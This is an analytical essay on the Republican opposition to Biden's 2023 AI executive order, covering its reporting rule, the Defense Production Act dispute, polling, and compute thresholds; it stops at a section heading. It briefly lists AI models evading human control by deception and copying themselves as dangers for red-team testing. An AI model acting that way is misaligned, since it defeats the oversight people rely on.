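# The Republican case against Biden's AI executive order in 2024

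## What the order required and how its repeal became a Republican pledge

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. Most of it assigned work to federal agencies, but one short part legally required private companies to report to the government if they developed the most powerful AI models or owned the largest computing clusters. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its election platform to repeal the order, which lasted less than fifteen months.

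Opponents made three independent arguments against the order, though they often combined them. The legal argument was that no statute allowed Biden to make companies report. The economic argument was that the reporting requirement, and the computing threshold that triggered it, would hold back American innovation. The political argument was that the order imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

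An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It doesn't need a vote in Congress, but it must rest on power granted by the Constitution or an existing law. A later president can revoke it with a signature, but the actions agencies have already taken under it are harder to undo. To withdraw a final rule, which is a regulation with the force of law, an agency must go through rulemaking again, as the policy analyst Divyansh Kaushik explained in Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order*. Donald Trump therefore needed a second order in January 2025, after he had revoked Biden's. It directed officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

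### Duties, instructions and requests

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It listed eight principles: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, equity and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, counted some 150 separate requirements in the order, and very few of them bound private companies.

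The order's main requirement for private companies was section 4.2(a), the reporting rule. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that works across many tasks and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious danger. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

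These companies had to report their training activities and plans, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately looking for flaws and harmful behavior in a system. Until the government wrote testing guidance, this covered any tests a company had already run on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

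Until Commerce set other conditions, the rule applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, Biden set a much lower threshold of 10^23. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second within one data center. At full capacity, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Section 4.2(a) required no license or approval, so a company that had filed its reports could then train and release its model.

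In the same part of the order, Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. This requirement did not bind anyone when he signed the order. He based it on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the dispute over the Defense Production Act does not apply to it.

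Nearly everything else was an instruction to agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming it. The Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological hazards. The Treasury had to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity at financial institutions. Some of this work could become binding rules for people outside government. Biden told officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure. By July 2024, the order had already led to a final rule on how nondiscrimination requirements apply to AI in health programs, Defense One reported.

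The least binding parts of the order were guidance and encouragement. NIST's guidelines were voluntary for companies. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies, and Biden only "encouraged" them to consider acting. An unnamed source at a technology trade association told the news outlet Nextgov/FCW that many of the order's deadlines had passed by the summer of 2024, and that repeal would "likely be inconsequential" apart from ending the continuing reports under the Defense Production Act. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law disagreed, warning that agencies would be "flying blind" without the order's requirement that they test their own systems for bias.

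### The pledge

The promise of repeal takes up two sentences of the platform. The Republican Party (2024) promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In its place, the party said it would support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage appears in the third chapter, on the economy, under the heading "Champion Innovation", between paragraphs on cryptocurrency and space. Repeal is not among the twenty headline promises at the front of the document.

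The platform includes two of the opposition's three arguments, on innovation and ideology, but omits the legal one, which Republican lawyers had put most formally. Twenty state attorneys general had called the AI order unlawful in a letter to the Commerce Department early in 2024, and Republicans had repeated the charge at a House hearing in March. The platform doesn't make that charge against the order, though its cryptocurrency paragraph, just above, calls the Democrats' conduct "unlawful".

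The platform committee adopted the text on 8 July 2024 (The Daily Signal, 2024). TIME mistakenly dated the adoption to 8 June. Delegates to the party's convention approved the text on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Neither the party nor the Trump campaign explained the pledge to reporters who asked. Fortune noted that Trump mentioned AI once in his 92-minute convention speech, to say how much electricity it would need.

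### How the parties came apart

Five years earlier, AI had hardly been a partisan subject. In 2019 Trump became the first president to sign an executive order on AI, telling agencies to prioritize AI research and to "protect civil liberties, privacy and American values" in applying the technology. In the last weeks of his term he signed another, on "trustworthy" AI in the federal government. Fortune reported that those policies carried over into Biden's administration. In the summer of 2024, Aaron Cooper of BSA, a software industry trade group, still saw "a lot of similarity" between the two presidents' approaches.

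Congress also worked on AI across party lines. MeriTalk lists two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, as the leaders of a Senate AI working group. They held a series of forums to teach senators and their staff about the technology.

Trump first promised to repeal the order at a rally in Cedar Rapids, less than five weeks after Biden signed it. Barton (2023), in *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*, dates the rally to 2 December. Trump told the crowd that he would "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he also claimed that Biden's homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had used AI to censor political speech. The order was a poor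 target for that complaint because, as Defense One observed, it did not deal with social media moderation beyond a push for watermarks and for standards on AI-generated content.

Four days later, House Republicans held a hearing on the order that went quite differently. The House Oversight Committee's transcript, *White House Policy on AI* (2024), records that Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a witness for the Republican majority, found "much to applaud" in the order, particularly its attention to dual-use foundation models. His main worry was that it did too little to make agencies adopt AI. Ho, another majority witness, called the order and its accompanying draft guidance "important steps". Kate Goodloe of BSA praised several parts of the order but reserved judgment on the reporting rule, whose effects she thought would depend on how officials carried it out. The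 fourth majority witness, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, spent most of his time on faults in the draft guidance.

Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who was presiding, said Biden had invoked "extraordinary emergency powers" to make companies report. But she thought he had mostly told agencies to address specific high-risk uses of AI and had left the technology itself alone, which she called "a critical distinction". By March she was calling his use of those powers, under the Defense Production Act, illegal.

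Some Republicans proposed stricter rules than the order's. On 16 April 2024 the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, in a letter to the leaders of the Senate group (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). They asked Congress to consider a permanent framework against four extreme risks: biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The framework would keep the order's threshold of 10^26 operations but require much more than reporting. Developers above the threshold would have to notify an oversight body before training, build in safeguards against the four risks, and obtain a license before release. In December, Ho had warned the House against this kind of licensing.

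The senators offered the letter as the start of a discussion, but their colleagues were slow to join it. A bipartisan Senate report that spring largely avoided the extreme risks, according to Roll Call (2024), and Romney was still complaining in June that the country had done nothing to restrict the most dangerous uses. That December, the four turned their framework into a bill with a fifth senator, the Democrat Maggie Hassan, whose office announced it in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The group's two Republicans, Romney and Moran, did not represent a wing of their party, but they had proposed something stricter than Biden's order three months before the Republican platform called the order dangerous.

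### What Republican voters thought

All of this was a split among politicians. Republican voters, as far as pollsters asked them, mostly liked what was in the order.

The polling firm Ipsos interviewed 1,120 adults online on 7 and 8 November 2023, a week after the signing. It asked how far they supported or opposed ten "proposed policy initiatives around AI", drawn from the order. The questionnaire, Ipsos (2023), mentions neither Biden nor the order. Three quarters of the sample supported "standards, tools, and tests" to make AI safe. Ipsos's summary, *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*, reports that more than 70% of Republicans and of Democrats supported testing standards, and also guidance to stop landlords and federal programs from using algorithms that discriminate. Republican support for the anti-discrimination guidance counts against the charge of radical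 leftism. Fewer Republicans supported more federal money for AI research (43%) or making it easier for skilled immigrants to stay (39%).

Leaving out Biden's name may well have raised the Republican figures. None of the ten items covered compulsory reporting to the government, so the poll did not measure opinion on the one part of the order that companies had to obey.

A second poll asked about the order itself. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*, from the AI Policy Institute, reported that 64% of Republicans supported it, against 69% of all voters, in a sample of 1,132 registered voters. Of all respondents, 71% wanted stronger testing and monitoring of large training runs, and 10% thought such requirements restricted companies too much. The institute advocates slower AI development, and the wording of its later work is a reason to treat its results with caution. In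 June 2024 it asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three quarters of both Republicans and Democrats chose the careful approach, but TIME described that option as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which few people would oppose.

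Polls without a campaigning sponsor show a milder version of the same pattern. In another 2023 Ipsos survey, which Voice of the People cites in *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI*, 31% of Republicans wanted the government to play a major role in overseeing AI and 53% a minor one, compared with 45% and 48% of Democrats. The Pew Research Center found in August 2023 that 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought regulation would go too far, according to Governing (2023). In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Maryland survey of registered voters who first read arguments on both sides, large majorities in both parties backed seven proposals on deepfakes and on AI that makes potentially harmful decisions.

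So Republican voters wanted some rules, though somewhat less strongly than Democrats did. None of these polls included a question on whether the next president should repeal the order, and a voter can like a policy and still object to a president imposing it alone. Fortune pointed out that AI was also not a top concern for voters in 2024, so promising repeal carried little political risk, even if many Republicans would have kept the order's contents.

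### Why the party turned

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed a growing bipartisan push for legislation. He thought Biden should have worked with Congress first, according to a statement the institute published as *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*. The timing gives his argument some support, since Trump's promise came within weeks of the order and Mace's tone hardened within months.

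Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the senior Democrat on Mace's subcommittee, had answered this criticism in March. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) records him saying that Congress had 28 AI bills before it and had passed none. By his count, that Congress had enacted only 31 laws in all, and half of them named post offices. He argued that when one branch fails to act on something urgent, the president has an obligation to act. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, conceded that Congress was too slow but denied that this gave the president "the right to legislate for us".

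Connolly and Thierer could both be right, because Connolly was defending Biden's decision to act, while Thierer's claim is about what the decision caused. But Connolly's numbers weaken Thierer's claim. Congress passed so little that it is hard to show the order killed an AI law that would otherwise have passed, and Thierer names no bill in his statement that was close. The April letter and the December bill also show that some of the bipartisan work continued. Trump's complaint in Iowa was about censorship, and he could have made it even if Biden had consulted Congress.

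Money is the other common explanation for the pledge. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, attacked the regulation of "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are the operations that the order's computing threshold counts). He said his firm would "support like-minded candidates". TIME reported that Trump said on a podcast in June 2024 that "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million. He did not name the donors in that remark. In July Horowitz and his partner Marc Andreessen endorsed Trump. Fortune reported that, on their own podcast, Horowitz read the platform's pledge aloud, said it "sounds like a good plan to me", and mentioned that the two had discussed the proposals with Trump over dinner.

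Trump promised to repeal the order months before he spoke of the $12 million or received the endorsement, so neither can explain where the promise came from. They may have shaped its wording. In Iowa, Trump emphasized free speech, but by July the complaint about innovation, which the investors shared, came first. This is weak evidence at most, because the same chapter of the platform promises to cut regulation of every sort.

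The pledge probably entered the Republican platform because Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, and the platform was his. His campaign presented it as "President Trump's 2024 Republican Party Platform". On this account, the arguments about innovation and ideology gave the party reasons for a position its nominee had already taken. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 by listing it in section 2 of Executive Order 14148, according to the legal database CounselStack.

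## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the reporting rule

The legal argument, which the Republican platform left out, was mainly about section 4.2(a), the reporting rule. To make a private company hand over information, a president "must point to a source of that power", according to *The AI Executive Order*, a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm's lawyers ended by asking whether the Defense Production Act covered these disclosures, but did not answer the question.

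### What the Act contains

Congress gave the Act seven titles in 1950 and let four of them expire in 1953, including those that allowed the government to requisition property and set wages and prices, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Three remain. Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the production of goods needed for defense. Title VII contains the Act's definitions and other powers, including section 705.

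Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person and require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. It also lets him gather information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense.

Biden's order cited the Act without naming a section. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) inferred that he meant section 705, because the order and the section both mention information, reports and records. They also cited Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, who said in January 2024 that her department was using the Act "to do a survey" of companies that train large language models.

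Critics argued that the Defense Production Act exists to increase production, whereas the rule only required companies to report information. They also argued that the Act is for emergencies, that there was no emergency, and that duties this broad and open-ended are for Congress to impose.

### Production and paperwork

In their February 2024 letter to Raimondo, the 20 attorneys general argued that the Act lets a president order materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology, according to the Utah Attorney General's summary. They accused Biden of giving the Commerce Department a "gatekeeping function" over AI, Fox News reported. At the House hearing that March, Adam Thierer said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head".

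Another witness that day, Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, set out the argument most fully. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) wrote that the Act deals with one kind of risk, a threat to "the ability of the domestic industrial base to supply materials and services". He saw no such threat, because the United States led the world in AI and the order itself described the technology as advancing at "rapid speed". He thought the rule would not increase supply and, if anything, would discourage companies from building models large enough to fall under it. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order told companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information," according to the House Oversight Committee's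 transcript.

Section 705 is a power to collect information, so using it naturally produces reports. The objection would be strong if Biden had used Title I or Title III instead. The reports must still serve a purpose of the Act. The duty to disclose large computing clusters best fits the Act's wording on industry studies, since it amounts to an inventory of industrial capacity. Red-teaming results fit that wording less obviously. The order linked them to the Act by giving the rule's purpose as the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which treats safety as part of supply.

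In the memo, Bullock and colleagues defended that link and called two objections "legally dubious": that the Act "is about production… not restriction", and that AI was not a national emergency. Mohar Chatterjee and Brendan Bordelon had reported both objections in Politico in January 2024. Bullock and colleagues argued that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding is, and they doubted that a court would find the security flaws of a dangerous new technology irrelevant to a law meant to promote national security.

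The rule's defenders also had precedents. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security has long used section 705 to survey industries that matter for defense. Its 2018 assessment of the supply chain for the C-17 military transport aircraft included more than ten pages on manufacturers' spending on physical security and cybersecurity. In 1994 the department published an assessment of the American AI industry.

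Two of the critics seemed unaware of this history at the hearing. When Burchett asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies "rather than to encourage production", Thierer said, "Not that I am aware of," and Chilson could think of no earlier case. Yet Chilson's written testimony says section 705 is most commonly used for industry assessments. He may have meant that those assessments encourage production by showing the government where to spend Title III money. If so, he had a fair point, since nothing in the order tied the AI reports to such spending. But the text of section 705 does not require a plan to spend.

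### Whether the Act needs an emergency

Nancy Mace told the hearing that the Act was for "time of war or national emergency", that the country was not at war, and that if AI was an emergency, "it is not a temporary one". Chilson argued that AI had developed over decades and that the order neither identified an emergency nor specified when it would end. He considered most of the harms the order listed, such as fraud and discrimination, to be ordinary subjects for legislation.

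The Act's text weighs against the Republican argument that its powers require an emergency. Section 705 does not mention one, as Bullock and colleagues pointed out, and the Act's statement of policy speaks of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Even Title I, the most coercive part, does not depend on a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would confine Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. That change would be unnecessary if the Act already contained such a limit.

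The president does need a connection to "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly widened. In 1950 it covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and, after the attacks of September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure, which can be "physical or cyber-based". A study of models that might help someone attack a power grid would seem to fall under protecting critical infrastructure, whether or not the models themselves count as infrastructure.

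In the same memo, Bullock and colleagues conceded more to the critics than the phrase "legally dubious" suggests. When President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Act in 1992, he objected that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. They did not consider Bush's remark binding, but they took it as a sign that Biden's "aggressive use" of the section was unusual and raised "potentially troubling issues" of executive overreach. They also found it odd that the order required reports on an "ongoing basis", with no end date, because earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single moment.

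The critics' second argument is their strongest, because a duty to report every large training run indefinitely looks more like regulation than a study. The argument also does not depend on whether there was an emergency or on a narrow definition of production.

### How much Congress had handed over

Finally, Chilson argued that the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, and that the president could not use the Act as a shortcut. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar complaint about the separation of powers. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, replied, as Connolly had, that Congress had failed to act.

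Whether section 705 allowed the reporting rule depended on the authority Congress had already delegated. Congress could not expand that authority by failing to act or narrow it with bills it had not passed.

The most careful case for a narrow delegation came after the election, in a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, accepted that section 705 was the plausible source of the rule and that its "broad language" appeared to give the president significant discretion. But the section allows only what is necessary or appropriate "to the enforcement or administration" of the Act, so in Mehra's view the information collected must help make critical goods and services available for defense. Mehra drew on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, an appeals court case about an order of President Clinton's, to argue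 that a president must show a clear "nexus" between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Mehra found no such nexus in Biden's reasons, such as fraud, bias and the displacement of workers.

Mehra's description of those reasons is open to challenge. The passage on fraud and bias comes from the order's opening section, which introduces the whole document. The reporting rule was aimed at dual-use foundation models, which the order defined by dangers much closer to national defense. Mehra also thought courts would probably defer to Trump if he used the Act to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. That requirement would overlap heavily with Biden's, so much of the disagreement is about how Biden justified the rule and how broad he made it.

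Another argument relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts want clear permission from Congress before accepting a claim of power with vast economic or political significance. Mehra admitted that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, not presidents' orders, and he had no figures for what the rule would cost. The doctrine is a poor fit for a rule that requires companies to report but not to get a license, though it fits an open-ended reporting duty better than a single survey.

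In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the practice by which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now had to find the best reading themselves, so Commerce could no longer win just by showing that its view of "national defense" was reasonable. But the Court also recognized that Congress can leave decisions to the executive, and it gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that does so. Section 705 uses that word and adds "in his discretion". The ruling made the Act's outer limits easier to contest, but probably left the president considerable discretion within them.

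A court would probably have upheld a one-time survey of AI developers and their computing clusters, based on the Act's text and history. It was less clear that a court would have upheld the permanent reporting duty, and the government would have had to explain what the reports were for.

### The lawsuit that did not test the rule

No court appears to have ruled on whether the Act allowed the reporting rule. Critics raised the possibility of a challenge early in 2024, but nobody had brought one by July, according to Bullock and colleagues. Commerce had said by 29 January that it was already requiring reports, yet it had published almost nothing about them. It proposed a formal regulation only in September, and Trump revoked the order four months later.

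The only lawsuit critics filed was over documents. On 26 January 2024 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of the political network built by the industrialist Charles Koch, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It had asked Commerce and NIST in November for records on why the administration had invoked the Defense Production Act, and neither had responded. Americans for Prosperity wrote in *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) that AI "is a reality, not an emergency". Winning the suit would have given the foundation the records but left the reporting rule in force.

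The companies that had to report were the obvious plaintiffs, but they had reasons not to sue. Many of the leading developers had already voluntarily promised the White House some disclosures. Refusing to comply was also risky because the Act carries criminal penalties. William Timmons asked at the hearing whether chief executives or board members could go to jail, and no witness could tell him how the government would enforce the rule.

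### The same Act under Trump

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump used Title I of the Act to direct General Motors, General Electric and other companies to make ventilators. This was much more coercive than requiring reports, but it easily meets the test set by critics of the reporting rule, because there was an emergency and the order was for production.

Trump's order on meat is harder to defend. In April 2020 he designated meat-processing plants as critical infrastructure and directed them to stay open. Mehra thought this went beyond the Act, because the rest of the food industry could make up for a meat shortage, and was consistent in criticizing Biden on similar grounds for using Title I to speed up production of baby formula. Someone who accepts that meat plants are a matter of national defense would struggle to explain why AI models capable of helping to make biological weapons are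 not.

A sharper test of the Defense Production Act came in Trump's second term, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against the AI developer Anthropic. The company was refusing to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and said he would invoke the act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday.

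The day after Hegseth's threat, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compared it with Biden's rule. Biden had used Title VII to collect information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called that "an enormous escalation" and "orders of magnitude more coercive" than the reporting requirements that Republicans had called overreach.

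Whether Title I would have allowed Hegseth's demand depended on what he wanted from Anthropic. If he wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, the government could say it was buying the same product on different terms, and rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone. If he wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions, that would look much more like compelling a company to make something new. Rozenshtein thought the Act did not clearly authorize that. Commerce's regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply.

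The critics' 2024 premises also count against Hegseth. He could claim more plausibly than Biden that he was seeking production, at least if he wanted only the existing model. But if the Act requires an emergency, a contract dispute was not one. And if Congress should write the rules for AI, it should write them for military AI too, as Rozenshtein concluded.

Chilson warned in 2024 that Biden's order offered "no limiting principle" and that others would "continue to walk down this road". Hegseth's threat to use Title I against Anthropic gives that warning some support. Rozenshtein observed that Biden's precedent made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But Title I had been available to presidents since 1950, and Hegseth could have made the threat without a reporting rule under Title VII.

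He probably never carried out the threat. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service reviewed recent uses of the Act, and its examples from Trump's second term involved minerals and energy. It probably would have mentioned an order forcing an AI company to supply the military.

### Amendment and renewal

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, though Mace had complained that the powers Biden claimed had "no logical sunset". The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four exceptions, and section 705 is not one of them. Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November. If Biden's order had still been in force, its reporting rule would have had no statutory basis during the lapse. In December Congress extended the Act again, to 30 September 2026.

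The Act's renewal gave critics a chance to change it. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* had urged Congress to narrow the Act's permitted uses and require congressional approval for new interpretations. The House bill that would tie Title I to emergencies would partly do this, and would renew the Act until 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August the Senate had no companion bill. None of the main changes in the Research Service's summary would limit the power to demand information from companies.

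Trump's administration kept using the Act after the September deadline. On 8 October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million in Title III money for refineries. Later that month officials promised $42 million toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). These announcements suggest that Congress extended the Act again but do not prove it, because the money came from a fund that Congress had made available until September 2027. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical history for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) blamed administrations of both parties for subsidizing favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

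Commerce still surveys industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. Newsroom America categorizes the survey under the Defense Production Act.

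## Whether the reporting rule and its computing threshold held back innovation

The Republican platform's complaint that the order "hinders AI Innovation" could apply to many parts of the order. The reporting rule is the natural place to test it because companies had to obey the rule. How far the critics were right depends on how large a project had to be for the rule to apply and what companies then had to do.

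### How large a model had to be

The order (Federal Register, 2023) set its thresholds in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second could, in theory, train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

Real clusters run well below full speed. Suppose a company got 40% of full speed from Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, which can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training a model at the limit would then take about 69 million chip-hours, or three months on 32,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost $140 million to $210 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. A cluster at the limit would contain roughly 100,000 of these chips, or about half as many if Commerce counted the faster 8-bit arithmetic.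 The order did not specify which to count.

The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, was far lower. On the same assumptions, that much computing would cost $140,000 to $210,000, which a small startup or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. In June 2024 a startup called EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with just over 10^24 operations.

The rule only required companies above a threshold to report. Officials could not use it to delay or refuse a model, though they could have under the license that Romney and his colleagues proposed. The rule's only direct burden on innovation was therefore the work of reporting.

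### Five thousand hours a year

Commerce first collected the reports through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing the largest models. On 11 September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the department if it planned, within six months, to start a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster above the limit. Commerce would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

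The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year on it. Even at $300 an hour, that would cost each company about $100,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the cost of a training run at the threshold.

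These were the Commerce Department's own estimates, and the work could have grown under its proposal. Besides the subjects in the order, the department could ask about any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. A company would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. After its last large project, it would still have to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report. A company could not know in advance how much Commerce would ask, and that uncertainty is a better argument against the rule than the estimated hours.

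In its proposal, Commerce also narrowed the definition of a cluster by raising the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, but widened it by no longer requiring the machines to be in one data center. Commerce left biological models for a separate survey, so the estimate of zero to 15 companies probably excluded developers like EvolutionaryScale.

Commerce invited comments until 11 October. In Omaar (2024), *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, objected to computing thresholds. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so no company had to file the quarterly reports.

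### Staying small or moving abroad

Chilson told the House that the rule would discourage companies from building models large enough to fall under it. Any threshold creates some incentive of this kind. But the paperwork would cost a tiny fraction of what the model costs, so giving up a better model to avoid it makes sense only if a company expects heavier burdens to follow.

American companies could not easily have avoided the reporting rule by moving abroad either. Commerce's proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents, and companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches. To avoid it, an American company would have had to reincorporate in another country and probably replace many of its staff.

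There is little sign that companies tried to stay below the reporting threshold. In 2024, while Commerce was already collecting reports, Elon Musk's company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, about the size at which the reporting duty began. The duty did not stop a new entrant from building at that scale. But one company's decision can't show that nobody else held back, and the rule was in force too briefly to measure its effect on investment.

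### Small companies and open-source developers

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in July 2024 that regulating AI would help the largest companies and hurt their smaller rivals. The same month, Andreessen and Horowitz published their "Little Tech" agenda, in which they called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had warned when Biden signed the order that it would keep new competitors out of the market.

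The economics behind this argument are sound, because a startup can't spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over billions of dollars in revenue as a large company can. But the reporting rule applied only to projects that cost far more than the reports, so the burden fell on the large companies that Cruz thought regulation would protect. A startup training a general model had nothing to report unless it could spend well over $100 million on one training run. The argument is much stronger against the biological threshold, which a small company could cross for what it would pay a few employees.

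A later dispute shows how much the objection depends on where the threshold is set. In October 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked a draft safety bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him as saying the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes) reports that he repeated the warning in November and put the leading models at roughly 10^27. Biden's threshold was ten times higher than the one Sacks opposed, so his complaint about startups applies less strongly to it. Still, a leading developer wrote the bill, which fits the suspicion that large companies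 seek rules their rivals will struggle to meet.

Open-source developers had a related worry. In an open letter to Biden in late 2023, a group of investors and researchers argued that the order defined dual-use foundation models too broadly, and feared it would catch small companies and open-source projects that could not keep up with the reporting. The definition started at "tens of billions of parameters", a size that several freely available models had already reached.

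However, developers of a large general model had to report only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, and no prominent open model was close to that in 2023. Llama 3.1, the largest open model Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, a little over a third of the threshold. Commerce's proposal would have applied to training runs above the threshold, so, as written, it would not have required a report from a hobbyist who did a small amount of extra training on someone else's large model.

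The signers could still reasonably object that the commerce secretary had the power to lower the threshold without asking Congress. Some of the questions also made little sense for open models, since a developer that publishes its weights has no reason to guard them afterwards. But the Commerce Department showed no sign of wanting to stop open development. In July 2024 one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, completed a study of open models that the order had called for, and advised against restricting them for the time being.

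### A target list for spies

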